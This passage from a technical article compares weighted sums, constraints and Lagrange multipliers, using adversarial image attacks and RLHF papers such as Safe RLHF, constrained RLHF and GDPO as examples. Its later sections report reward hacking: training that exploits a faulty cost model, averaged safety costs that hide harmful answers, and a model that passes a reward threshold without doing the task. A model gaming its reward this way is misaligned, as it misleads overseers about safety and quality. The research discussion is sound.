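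However, a limit doesn't make the optimiser stop once the classifier is wrong. With a limit of 1 in the toy model, both images get a distortion of 1, as they did with λ at 1. Image A still has twice the distortion it needs, and the attack on B still fails. The limit does let the attacker know the largest possible distortion in advance, and changing the units of the attack loss doesn't affect that maximum. Mądry and colleagues wanted to know how a classifier performs in the worst case within a limit, so unnecessary distortion didn't matter to them.

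The limit also has to be small enough to keep the image recognisable. They point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the label. They cite an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy with a limit of 0.7 as a sign that its tests used too weak an attack.

### Separating the direction of a change from its size

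Rony and colleagues wanted the smallest successful change without a search over weights. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), uses cross-entropy only to choose a direction. At each step, it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss and rescales it to a set length, so the size of the loss has no effect.
2. It adds this step to the change made so far.
3. It checks whether the current image already fools the classifier. If so, it makes the allowed size of the change 5% smaller, and otherwise 5% larger.
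4. It rescales the whole change to the new size.

The attack returns the smallest change that worked. Cross-entropy can grow without limit and add no distortion, because the size of the change depends only on whether the attack is succeeding. In the toy model, starting from a distortion of 1, the size drops below 0.5 for image A after 14 reductions and passes 2 for image B after 15 increases. The size then moves back and forth across the point where the attack begins to succeed. One increase followed by one decrease multiplies the size by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, which lets the attack home in gradually.

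The table compares average distortions when any wrong label counts as success. The number of gradient calculations is in brackets.

| Dataset | Weighted sum, full search | Weighted sum, one fixed weight | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.40 (54,007) | 1.59 (100) | 1.46 (100) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.173 (91) | 0.150 (100) |
| ImageNet | 0.469 (21,309) | 0.986 (48) | 0.383 (100) |

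DDN nearly matched the full search on digits and did slightly better on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DDN took under 10 minutes for 1,000 images, while the full search took more than 35 hours, but DDN failed on 0.4% of the images. The ImageNet distortions are less conclusive. Rony and colleagues' own version of the weighted-sum attack had a distortion of 0.469, well above the 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for the same type of classifier. DDN's best result, 0.362 with 1,000 steps, falls between the two.

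The weakness of a fixed weight is clearest for difficult targets. For each digit, Rony and colleagues looked at the wrong label that was hardest to produce. With about 100 steps, the weighted sum with a fixed weight succeeded in 31.7% of cases and DDN in all of them. They had tuned the fixed weight separately for each dataset and used the same DDN settings throughout, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

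### Reaching the boundary, then reducing distortion

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) observed that the weighted sum and DDN both waste steps moving back and forth across the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's label changes. Its method, boundary projection, first seeks a successful attack, then reduces the distortion.

In the first stage, the attack follows the gradient of the loss, with steps that start small and grow until the classifier misclassifies the image. This stage's objective doesn't include distortion, and the stage ends at the first adversarial image, however distorted. Reaching that image took 7 steps on average on digits and CIFAR-10, and 3 of the 20 steps available on ImageNet.

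The second stage reduces the distortion while trying to keep the loss constant, so it moves at right angles to the loss gradient, roughly parallel to the boundary. Suppose the change so far is 3 units straight towards the boundary and 4 units sideways, a total length of 5. To reduce the length to 4.5, the attack keeps the 3 units and shortens the sideways part to √(4.5² − 3²), or about 3.35. Shrinking the whole change by 10% would also give a length of 4.5, but it would leave only 2.7 units towards the boundary and might undo the attack.

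Real decision boundaries are curved, so the classifier sometimes labels the image correctly again. The attack then allows a little more distortion and crosses back over the boundary. The second stage therefore keeps checking whether the attack succeeds while it improves similarity.

Zhang and colleagues compared the four approaches with the same small budgets. For PGD, they tried several limits and kept the smallest distortion that worked for each image, so it used more computation in total than the table shows.

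| Attack | Gradients | ImageNet success | ImageNet distortion | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 for each limit | 100% | 1.85 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum, five weights | 100 | 100% | 1.70 | 99% | 0.56 |
| DDN | 20 | 99% | 1.18 | 100% | 0.63 |
| DDN | 100 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% | 0.21 |
| Boundary projection | 20 | 100% | 0.35 | 97% | 0.49 |
| Boundary projection | 100 | 100% | 0.28 | 97% | 0.30 |

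Boundary projection did best on ImageNet, and its advantage was greatest with only 20 gradients. On CIFAR-10 with 100 gradients, DDN had less distortion and a higher success rate than boundary projection. Distortion is averaged only over successful attacks, so a method that fails on difficult images can look better than it is. The weighted-sum method was run for far fewer steps than it was designed for, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

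Rounding also affects the comparison. Stored images use whole-number brightness levels, and the changes these attacks make are often smaller than one level. Boundary projection and DDN round the image at every step, so they can correct for the effect, while the weighted sum and PGD images were rounded only at the end. When Zhang and colleagues rounded boundary projection's images only at the end, its ImageNet distortion with 100 gradients rose from 0.28 to 1.43, not far below the weighted sum's 1.70. Much of boundary projection's lead over the weighted sum and PGD therefore seems to come from rounding rather than from separating the objectives.

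The comparison with DDN is fairer. With simple rounding at every step, boundary projection's distortion was 0.41 after 20 gradients and 0.32 after 100, compared with 1.18 and 0.43 for DDN. Both attacks separate the objectives in some way, so the lower distortion is evidence for moving along the boundary, not for separation in general.

These methods are harder to apply when resemblance means more than pixel distance. Rescaling a change to a given length takes one division, but there is no equally simple way to move an image to a given SSIM or LPIPS score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that measuring what people notice may be as hard as classification. A small pixel limit would rule out many of the colour and background changes that unrestricted attacks rely on.

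## Constraints in place of weights

An attacker who can't say how much attack success is worth a given loss of similarity may still know how much distortion is acceptable. A constraint uses that knowledge directly. The attacker optimises one objective, while the other only has to meet a stated level:

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε.

In an image attack, f could be the shortfall in attack success, g the distortion and ε the largest acceptable distortion. Ramirez and colleagues note that varying ε can reach every trade-off on the Pareto front, including those on non-convex parts that a weighted sum misses. Unlike a weight, ε also doesn't depend on the units of the attack loss.

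Resetting pixels enforces a pixel limit but not a limit on LPIPS or similar measures. The multiplier method needs only a measure's gradients, so it can handle these limits too.

### How the multiplier method works

The method uses a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ × (g(x) − ε), with λ at zero or above.

For any fixed λ this is an ordinary weighted sum, because λ × ε is a constant. But here λ is a multiplier, which the program adjusts during training. It repeats two steps:

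1. Descent on the model: it moves x a little in the direction that lowers L, using the current λ as the weight.
2. Ascent on the multiplier: it adds (g(x) − ε), times a step size, to λ. If λ falls below zero, it resets λ to zero.

The multiplier λ rises when distortion exceeds the limit, which penalises distortion more heavily, and falls when distortion is below the limit, which gives the attack objective more influence. It stops changing only when distortion is exactly at the limit, or when distortion is below the limit and λ is already zero. A weighted sum is the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero.

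The earlier example with the bulging front illustrates this. The shortfall was 1 − sin x, the distortion was 1 − cos x, and a distortion limit of 0.2 required a weight of 1.33. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero with a step size of 1, and the program finds the best x before each update. The distortion is 1 at first, which exceeds the limit by 0.8, so the multiplier rises to 0.8. The distortion then drops to 0.38, the multiplier rises to 0.98, and the distortion drops to 0.30. The multiplier continues to rise in smaller and smaller steps towards 1.33. In practice, the program usually takes only one or a few steps on x between updates, because finding the best x each time would require a full training run.

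### Why it oscillates, and how damping helps

The basic multiplier method doesn't converge on a concave Pareto front, as Degrave and Korshunova explain in their second post on tuning. The multiplier grows for as long as the solution violates the limit, so it is still large when the solution meets the limit. It then pushes the solution well inside the limit before falling back to zero. With no weight on the constraint, the solution drifts back over the limit and the cycle repeats. Stopping the run at a lucky moment can still give a good result, and Degrave and Korshunova suspect this is why the method looked reliable in some papers.

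Solving for the correct multiplier in advance and keeping it fixed doesn't help either. In the cosine and sine example with a distortion limit of 0.5, the sum has a maximum at the solution, so gradient descent moves away from it.

In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, gave a mathematical account of the oscillation and a cure for it. They treat the two updates as continuous motion and combine them into one equation. For a single variable, it is

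acceleration of x + A × (velocity of x) + (g − ε) × g′ = 0, where A = f″ + λ × g″.

This has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls x back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. If A is positive, the swings die out. In the cosine and sine example, A is about −1.15 at the solution, so the friction is negative and the swings grow. Ramirez and colleagues report that, depending on the limit, the basic method either oscillates around the solution or stops at one end of the range.

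The cure is to add a squared penalty, (c/2) × (g − ε)², to the Lagrangian. At the limit, both the penalty and its slope are zero, so the solution doesn't move. But the penalty does change the curvature around the solution, and in this example the friction there becomes −1.15 + 0.75c. Any c above about 1.54 makes it positive. The penalty has the same effect as replacing the weight λ with

λ + c × (g − ε),

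which drops as soon as the distortion does, whereas λ alone takes many steps to fall.

Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent form of damping, with a strength of 12, on the cosine and sine example. With a limit of 0.5, x was 0.524 (π/6) after 1,000 steps, giving a distortion of 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.87. No fixed weight in the plain sum leads to this solution. The method also found the right answer at the other limits they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

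The damping strength, c, doesn't need precise tuning. In one test, Platt and Barr tried to recover a grid of zeros and ones, with a single one in each row and column, from a noisy signal. The basic method kept oscillating, but any c from 0.02 to 2 stopped the oscillation. Their proof of convergence applies only near a solution, though, so a run that starts far away could still fail or settle on a poor solution.

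### Simpler ways to enforce a limit

Degrave and Korshunova also describe a rule without a multiplier, which works whether the Pareto front is convex or concave. While the solution violates the limit, the program takes steps to reduce only the violation. Otherwise, it takes a step to improve only the main objective. In the cosine and sine example, x rises until the distortion passes 0.5, moves back, and then hovers around the solution.

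Repairing a constraint whenever it is violated can fail in several ways. The repair may move the solution to where the main objective is almost flat. This could happen to an attack that restores too much of the original photograph, because a confident classifier's loss has almost no slope there. Each repair may also undo the progress made since the last one. And if the constraint applies to an average over a whole dataset, a small batch may violate it by chance and trigger unnecessary repairs.

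Another option is to keep a fixed weight but apply it only to the part of the distortion that exceeds the limit:

cos x + 2 × max(sin x − 0.5, 0).

Below the limit, only the attack matters, so x rises to π/6. Above it, the total still rises and then falls, but the wrecked picture now has a total of 1 and the picture at π/6 has a total of 0.87, so the minimum is at π/6. The table compares the options for a limit of 0.5.

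| Method | x | Shortfall | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, weight below 1 | 1.571 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain sum, weight above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge of 6 × (excess distortion)², no multiplier | 0.589 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Charge of 2 × excess distortion, no multiplier | 0.524 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Damped multiplier | 0.524 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The squared penalty alone lets distortion slightly exceed the limit, because it barely penalises a small excess. An unsquared penalty on the excess works as well as the multiplier here, provided its weight is above 1.73. A lower weight makes the wrecked image the minimum again, and gradient descent can still end there if it starts from a badly damaged image. The failure in this example therefore comes from penalising all the distortion, not from using a fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues make the same distinction by excluding penalties on violations from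 their criticism.

### Whether a multiplier is easier to tune

Ramirez and colleagues also tried the multiplier on their classification task, where the average probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They reused their 20 fixed weights as the multiplier's step sizes. The table shows five of them.

| Number used | Fixed weight: probability | Fixed weight: accuracy | Multiplier: probability | Multiplier: accuracy |
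|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

Only six fixed weights satisfied "at least 70%", and all six overshot it, with an accuracy of 74% at best. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target with an accuracy of 84%. The five smallest step sizes, including zero, missed it because the multiplier grew too slowly.

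In the successful runs, the multiplier ended at about 1.83. A fixed weight of 1.83 would probably have produced the same classifier. The method settled there without damping, which it wouldn't normally do on a concave part of the trade-off curve. The experiment is therefore evidence about ease of tuning, not about solutions that weighted sums can't reach. It is also very small, with a linear model and 400 data points. The multiplier added about 5% to the running time here and less than 2% in their test with the sparse network.

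They also argue that constraints make it harder to relax a requirement quietly, because raising the permitted level of unsafe answers visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be more natural when a quantity is a preference rather than a requirement, or a proxy with no clear threshold. The second case matters for adversarial images, because a person may notice a change in one picture but not in another with the same LPIPS score. An attacker who picks a threshold arbitrarily has only replaced an arbitrary weight with an arbitrary threshold, though the threshold is easier to interpret.

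They also accept that fixed weights are convenient and often good enough, which fits the strong results for well-tuned weighted sums in multi-task learning. But they argue that a trade-off can be acceptable without meeting a requirement.

Constrained training can also be difficult. Small batches give noisy estimates of the violation, the multiplier may oscillate or diverge, and damping adds more settings to tune. A model that meets the limit on its training data may break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues answer that fixed weights don't remove the noise or generalise any better. That seems right, but it still means that imposing a constraint doesn't guarantee the model will meet it.

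### Limiting harm in language models

Developers have used multipliers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's choices between answers. The usual conflict is between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge the two qualities separately, then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. A positive cost means the answer is harmful. They trained the language model to maximise the average reward, using a multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit.

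They compared this with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the multiplier. This is better evidence for a multiplier than the toy examples, though seven weights make a coarse search. A concave region in the Pareto front seems unlikely to explain the multiplier's advantage, since a flexible model can mix its outputs to fill one. The advantage may come from changing the weight during training.

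After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The multiplier explains only part of this improvement, because from the second round on the researchers also looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. Collecting separate judgements also helped. When the researchers instead collected a single overall preference, annotators agreed less often and harmlessness improved much less.

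Later researchers have mostly worked on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a method that does. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two multiplier-based versions converge to the best solution without first learning a separate reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and requires every version of the model that runs during training to meet the limits. An ordinary multiplier doesn't ensure this, because it rises only after a violation.

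### Limits in diffusion models

Diffusion models can use multipliers during training or generation. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) reports that earlier methods retrained the network each time the multiplier changed, and proposes updating the multiplier along with the denoising steps instead. Its constraints apply to averages over many outputs.

*Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) constrains each image individually, which is closer to what an attacker needs. Stable Diffusion works on a latent, but the requirement applies to the finished picture. At each step, the program therefore decodes the latent, measures how far the picture is from meeting the requirement, and corrects the latent using a Lagrangian method. An unrestricted attack could constrain a similarity measure in the same way, as long as the program can compute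 gradients through both the measure and the decoder.

*Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compares an adaptive multiplier with a fixed bias in models that generate text, molecules and playlists. The table shows the share of outputs that met the constraint.

| Method | Text | Molecules | Playlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.5% | 29.4% | 1.1% |
| Fixed bias | 81.9% | 41.4% | 1.7% |
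| Adaptive multiplier | 92.1% | 48.5% | 9.3% |

The multiplier added only about 3% overhead to generation, but it moved the playlists much further from the model's usual output, with a KL of 0.355 compared with 0.003 for the fixed bias. A stronger fixed bias might have closed some of the gap. Over 90% of the playlists still failed, so a multiplier doesn't guarantee that the outputs meet the limit.

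### When the constrained measure is faulty

An optimiser can exploit a constraint just as it can exploit a reward. If LPIPS does not detect some kind of visible damage, an attack with an LPIPS limit can cause any amount of it. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified about 96% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. Training could therefore favour harmful answers that the cost model misclassifies as safe.

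A constraint can still limit the damage, because the optimiser gains nothing by raising the measure above the required level. In the earlier example of nine units and a faulty gauge, the true value fell to 3.00 when the gauge's reading was part of the score. Each unit spent on tampering adds 2 to the reading, so if the reading only has to be at least 3, the optimiser spends 1.5 units on tampering and divides the rest equally between the other two attributes. The true value is then 3.87, which is better than 3.00 but worse than the 4.24 that results from ignoring the gauge.

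Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) deliberately use this property in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As training raised either reward, a separate evaluation score first rose and then fell. They call the turning point the reward's proxy point.

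The proxy points depend on each other. When Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation scores across both rewards, the best combination differed from the two points they had found separately. This makes early stopping difficult with several rewards, because one may pass its useful range before another reaches it.

They solve this by using the proxy points as constraints. In one version, the model stays as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while a multiplier holds each reward exactly at its proxy point. The multiplier can be negative, which pushes a reward back down after it overshoots. They report that such constraints improved the evaluation score.

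Finding the proxy points requires a more trustworthy measure than the rewards themselves. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other automatic measures of language quality and diversity, which also has faults. At first they needed several training runs, but they later developed a way to search for the points within a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward from a language model, and also relies on a separate measure, a second "gold" reward model, to find the proxy point.

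Limiting the distance from the original model doesn't remove the need for such a measure. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a KL penalty alone has not been enough to prevent reward hacking in language models either, and a KL limit would have a similar weakness.

### When the limit applies only to an average

A model that produces many outputs can meet a limit on their average by mixing extremes. The earlier coin toss between an untouched photograph and a wrecked one meets the distortion limit of 0.5 on average. Its average shortfall is also 0.5, lower than the 0.87 for the balanced image at π/6, so the useless mixture solves the constrained problem better.

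*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the same problem in language models "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which counts as safe even though the second answer is harmful. The paper tests this with a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint didn't make it safer.

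Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but switched to the average because it is hard to guarantee anything about all the answers a model might give. Peng and colleagues instead constrain the average of max(cost, 0). Safe answers count as zero and can't offset harmful ones, so this average is zero only if no answer is harmful. In practice, safe answers are used to train for helpfulness alone, and unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. This reduced the number of unsafe answers in the test where the average constraint had failed. The same change rules out the mixture of images, because its average excess distortion is 0.25 instead of zero.

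An attack that optimises each image separately avoids the problem if each image has its own limit and multiplier. The optimisation can also adjust each multiplier separately, which helps because the best weight differs so much between images. The problem returns when someone trains one generator to attack many images and limits only the average distortion.

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training example its own multiplier when tuning language models. They use the damped form of the method, which outperformed the undamped form in their tests. Across three tasks (safe answers, choosing when to use a tool, and ranking search results), they report fewer severe violations with little loss of performance.

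A limit on every answer can be too strict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead limits the average cost and applies a fixed penalty only when the average exceeds that limit. The paper argues that limiting every answer would make training brittle, because it would depend on the worst violation. One unusual or wrongly labelled example could then have a large effect on the whole model.

Hounie and colleagues deal with this by letting each limit rise by an amount u, with a penalty of β × u². Because u is squared, a small increase adds very little penalty, so most limits that restrict the model will rise slightly, while large violations are still heavily penalised. But someone still has to choose β, a fixed weight that determines how much violation to accept.

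## Conditional rewards and separate normalisation

Developers who tune a model on several rewards can also keep the objectives apart within one training run by putting each reward on a common scale before adding them, or by giving one reward only when another has reached a threshold. The first method still produces a weighted sum, but the second can favour a balanced image that no choice of weights in such a sum would select.

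### How GRPO compares outputs

GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the first section, scores each output against others for the same prompt. Many older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. GRPO became widely known through the language model DeepSeek-R1. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-R1 showed that a model can learn step-by-step reasoning from rewards for its final answers alone.

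When there are several rewards, training usually adds each output's scores into one total, then normalises the totals by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. To limit how far one group can move the model, the update gives no credit for changing a probability beyond a set ratio.

### What is lost by adding first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), at NVIDIA, argue in *GDPO* that adding the rewards before normalising them discards useful information. Suppose there are two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first output earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second output earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in the first section.)

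Their method, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁) ÷ sd₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean₂) ÷ sd₂.

With equal weights, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41. The program then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this rescaling, some runs failed to converge.

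Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can distinguish between three outputs that each total 1, where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. This seems to be a mistake when the weights are equal, because the two normalised rewards are then opposites and cancel. But GDPO can distinguish between outputs with equal totals in other cases. Suppose that of four outputs, one earns only the first reward, two earn only the second and one earns nothing. GRPO gives the three successful outputs the same advantage, while GDPO gives 0.63 to the output with the rarer reward and 0.37 to each of the other two successful outputs. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that outputs with equal totals can have different advantages under separate normalisation.

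GDPO is still a weighted sum. Apart from a constant, it multiplies each reward by its weight divided by its standard deviation, so the effective weights are recalculated for every prompt. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed reweighting rewards by their variance, because GRPO tended to optimise one objective to the detriment of the others.

Automatic weights can also discard information about how much scores differ. Suppose one image scores 0.9 for attack and 0.799 for similarity, while another scores 0.1 and 0.800. The first is clearly better overall, and GRPO gives it the higher advantage. But GDPO scales the attack and similarity differences to the same size, so they cancel and both images get an advantage of zero.

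### How GDPO performed

Liu and colleagues first trained small language models to call external software tools, using two rewards. One ranged from −3 to 3 and was based on whether the call was correct. The other was 0 or 1 and was based on the call's format. They trained for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four outputs per question, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
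|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Removing the division from GRPO also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model trained that way never learned the format. The correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's, so a plain sum probably gives format too little influence. Liu and colleagues didn't try other fixed weights on this task, and a better weight might have closed some of the gap.

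In the second experiment, three models were trained for 500 steps on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 16 outputs per problem. Each model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The following results are for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained, GRPO, GDPO | Responses over the limit: untrained, GRPO, GDPO |
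|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's, and fewer of its responses were too long. But neither method beat the untrained models, so GDPO's advantage was that it lost less accuracy when responses were shortened. The two methods were closer on the four other mathematics tests, and GRPO was slightly ahead in some cases.

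The smallest model's training was also less stable under GRPO than under GDPO. Under both methods, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply. Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to GRPO's inaccurate advantages, which is plausible, though the training curves alone don't establish the cause.

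The third experiment used 24,000 programming problems. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO's share of tests passed was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four test sets. With an added reward for running without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and slightly fewer bugs.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in a later comparison, reported in *CorrGRPO*. They trained programming models with seven rewards and averaged the share of problems solved across four test sets.

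| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO matched GRPO except in the largest model, where it was 1.6 points ahead. CorrGRPO, the paper's own method, keeps the sum of the rewards and changes only the divisor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which depends mostly on the rewards with the widest ranges. CorrGRPO's divisor uses the correlations between rewards, which don't depend on their ranges. Because the sum is the same, CorrGRPO ranks the outputs for each prompt exactly as GRPO does and changes only how strongly each prompt affects training. If other groups replicate its lead, normalising the rewards separately may matter less than setting the size of each update well.

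### When one objective is much easier

Liu and colleagues found that the model pursued the easier objective almost regardless of the weights. On the mathematics task, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Under GRPO, the share of AIME responses over the length limit was 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9% respectively, so only the reduction to 0.25 had a clear effect.

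GRPO's normalisation may be part of the reason. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only in the length term, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that term's weight. A weight of 0.25 then pushes towards short responses as strongly as a weight of 1.

Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but in the strict sense it is a bad trade-off, because both rewards measure what they should. Their remedy, which they take from earlier work, is a conditional reward:

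conditional r₂ = r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is a threshold. On the mathematics task, a short response earns the length reward only if it is also correct.

| Response | Plain sum | Length weight of 0.25 | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

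The lower weight correctly ranks long correct responses above short wrong ones but, unlike the conditional reward, still rewards shortening a wrong response.

They compared the two approaches on the 7B model. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the untrained model had an accuracy of 68.0% and exceeded the limit in 54.2% of responses.

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
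|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| Plain | 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Conditional | 1 | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Under GDPO, conditioning the length reward helped accuracy more than lowering its weight did, but it also allowed more long responses. A plain length weight below 0.25 might have had a similar effect, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one. Under GRPO, conditioning at full weight led to many more long responses and didn't improve average accuracy. The case for combining conditioning with GDPO is stronger, because GDPO with a conditional reward at full weight was about as accurate as GRPO with a conditional reward at a weight of 0.25 and produced about a quarter as many overlong responses.

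Conditioning also made the length weight more useful. As the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses rose steadily under both methods.

The reward weights still matter after conditioning, so Liu and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it forces the model to maximise the more important reward first. Suppose a model can answer a problem briefly with 60% accuracy or at length with 90% accuracy. With both weights at 1, the average reward is 1.2 for the brief approach (0.6 for accuracy plus 0.6 for length) and 0.9 for the long one, so training favours the less accurate approach. With a length weight of 0.25, the brief approach's average reward falls to 0.75, and training favours the long one.

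### Conditioning an image attack

The table shows how the two methods differ. It gives the GDPO advantages of the four invented images from the first section, taken as one group with equal weights. In the last column, an image receives its attack reward only if its similarity is at least 0.5.

| Candidate | Attack | Similarity | GDPO | GDPO with a conditional attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
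| Faint change | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| Recoloured background | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.51 |
| Added speckle | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Heavy blur | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.21 | −1.73 |

With separate normalisation, the recoloured image still ranks below both extremes. GDPO only replaces one set of weights with another, and no set gives this image the highest weighted sum. The conditional reward ranks it first because the heavy blur no longer receives any reward for fooling the classifier. This depends on a suitable threshold. At 0.6, the recoloured image would also lose its attack reward, and the faint change would rank first.

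### What conditioning costs

The conditional reward provides no signal about the second objective until an output reaches the threshold. If every image in a group has a similarity below 0.5, they all get an attack reward of zero, even if some come much closer to fooling the classifier. If the first reward is also all-or-nothing, the group may provide no signal at all.

Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *DECOMPOSER* when they trained language models to turn recorded notes into a music program. They used GDPO with one reward for reproducing the notes and another for readable code. A program received these rewards only if it ran, and a penalty otherwise. The original model rarely wrote valid programs, so the rewards were too sparse and unstable to train on directly.

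A model can also learn to pass the threshold without doing the task. When Kim and colleagues skipped the initial training on worked examples, the model learned to write short lists of notes that ran but captured almost none of the music. They solved both problems by training on examples first.

The threshold increases the reward an optimiser can gain from errors in the similarity measure. If the measure wrongly scored the heavily blurred image at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the image would gain 0.4 in similarity and also receive the full attack reward of 0.95. GRPO can use a reward that jumps at a threshold, but an attack that follows gradients would need a smoother version.

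A conditional reward in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) may be vulnerable to both kinds of exploitation. The method trains a model to rewrite prompts for an image generator. The reward is 0 unless the CLIP similarity between the picture and the original prompt exceeds a threshold. Above the threshold, it is e raised to the gain in aesthetic score, so a gain of one point multiplies the reward by about 2.7. Once a picture passes the CLIP test, matching the prompt more closely does not increase the reward. Only a higher aesthetic score does, and that score did worse than chance when Hong and colleagues tested it on pictures with visible faults.

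### Strict priority

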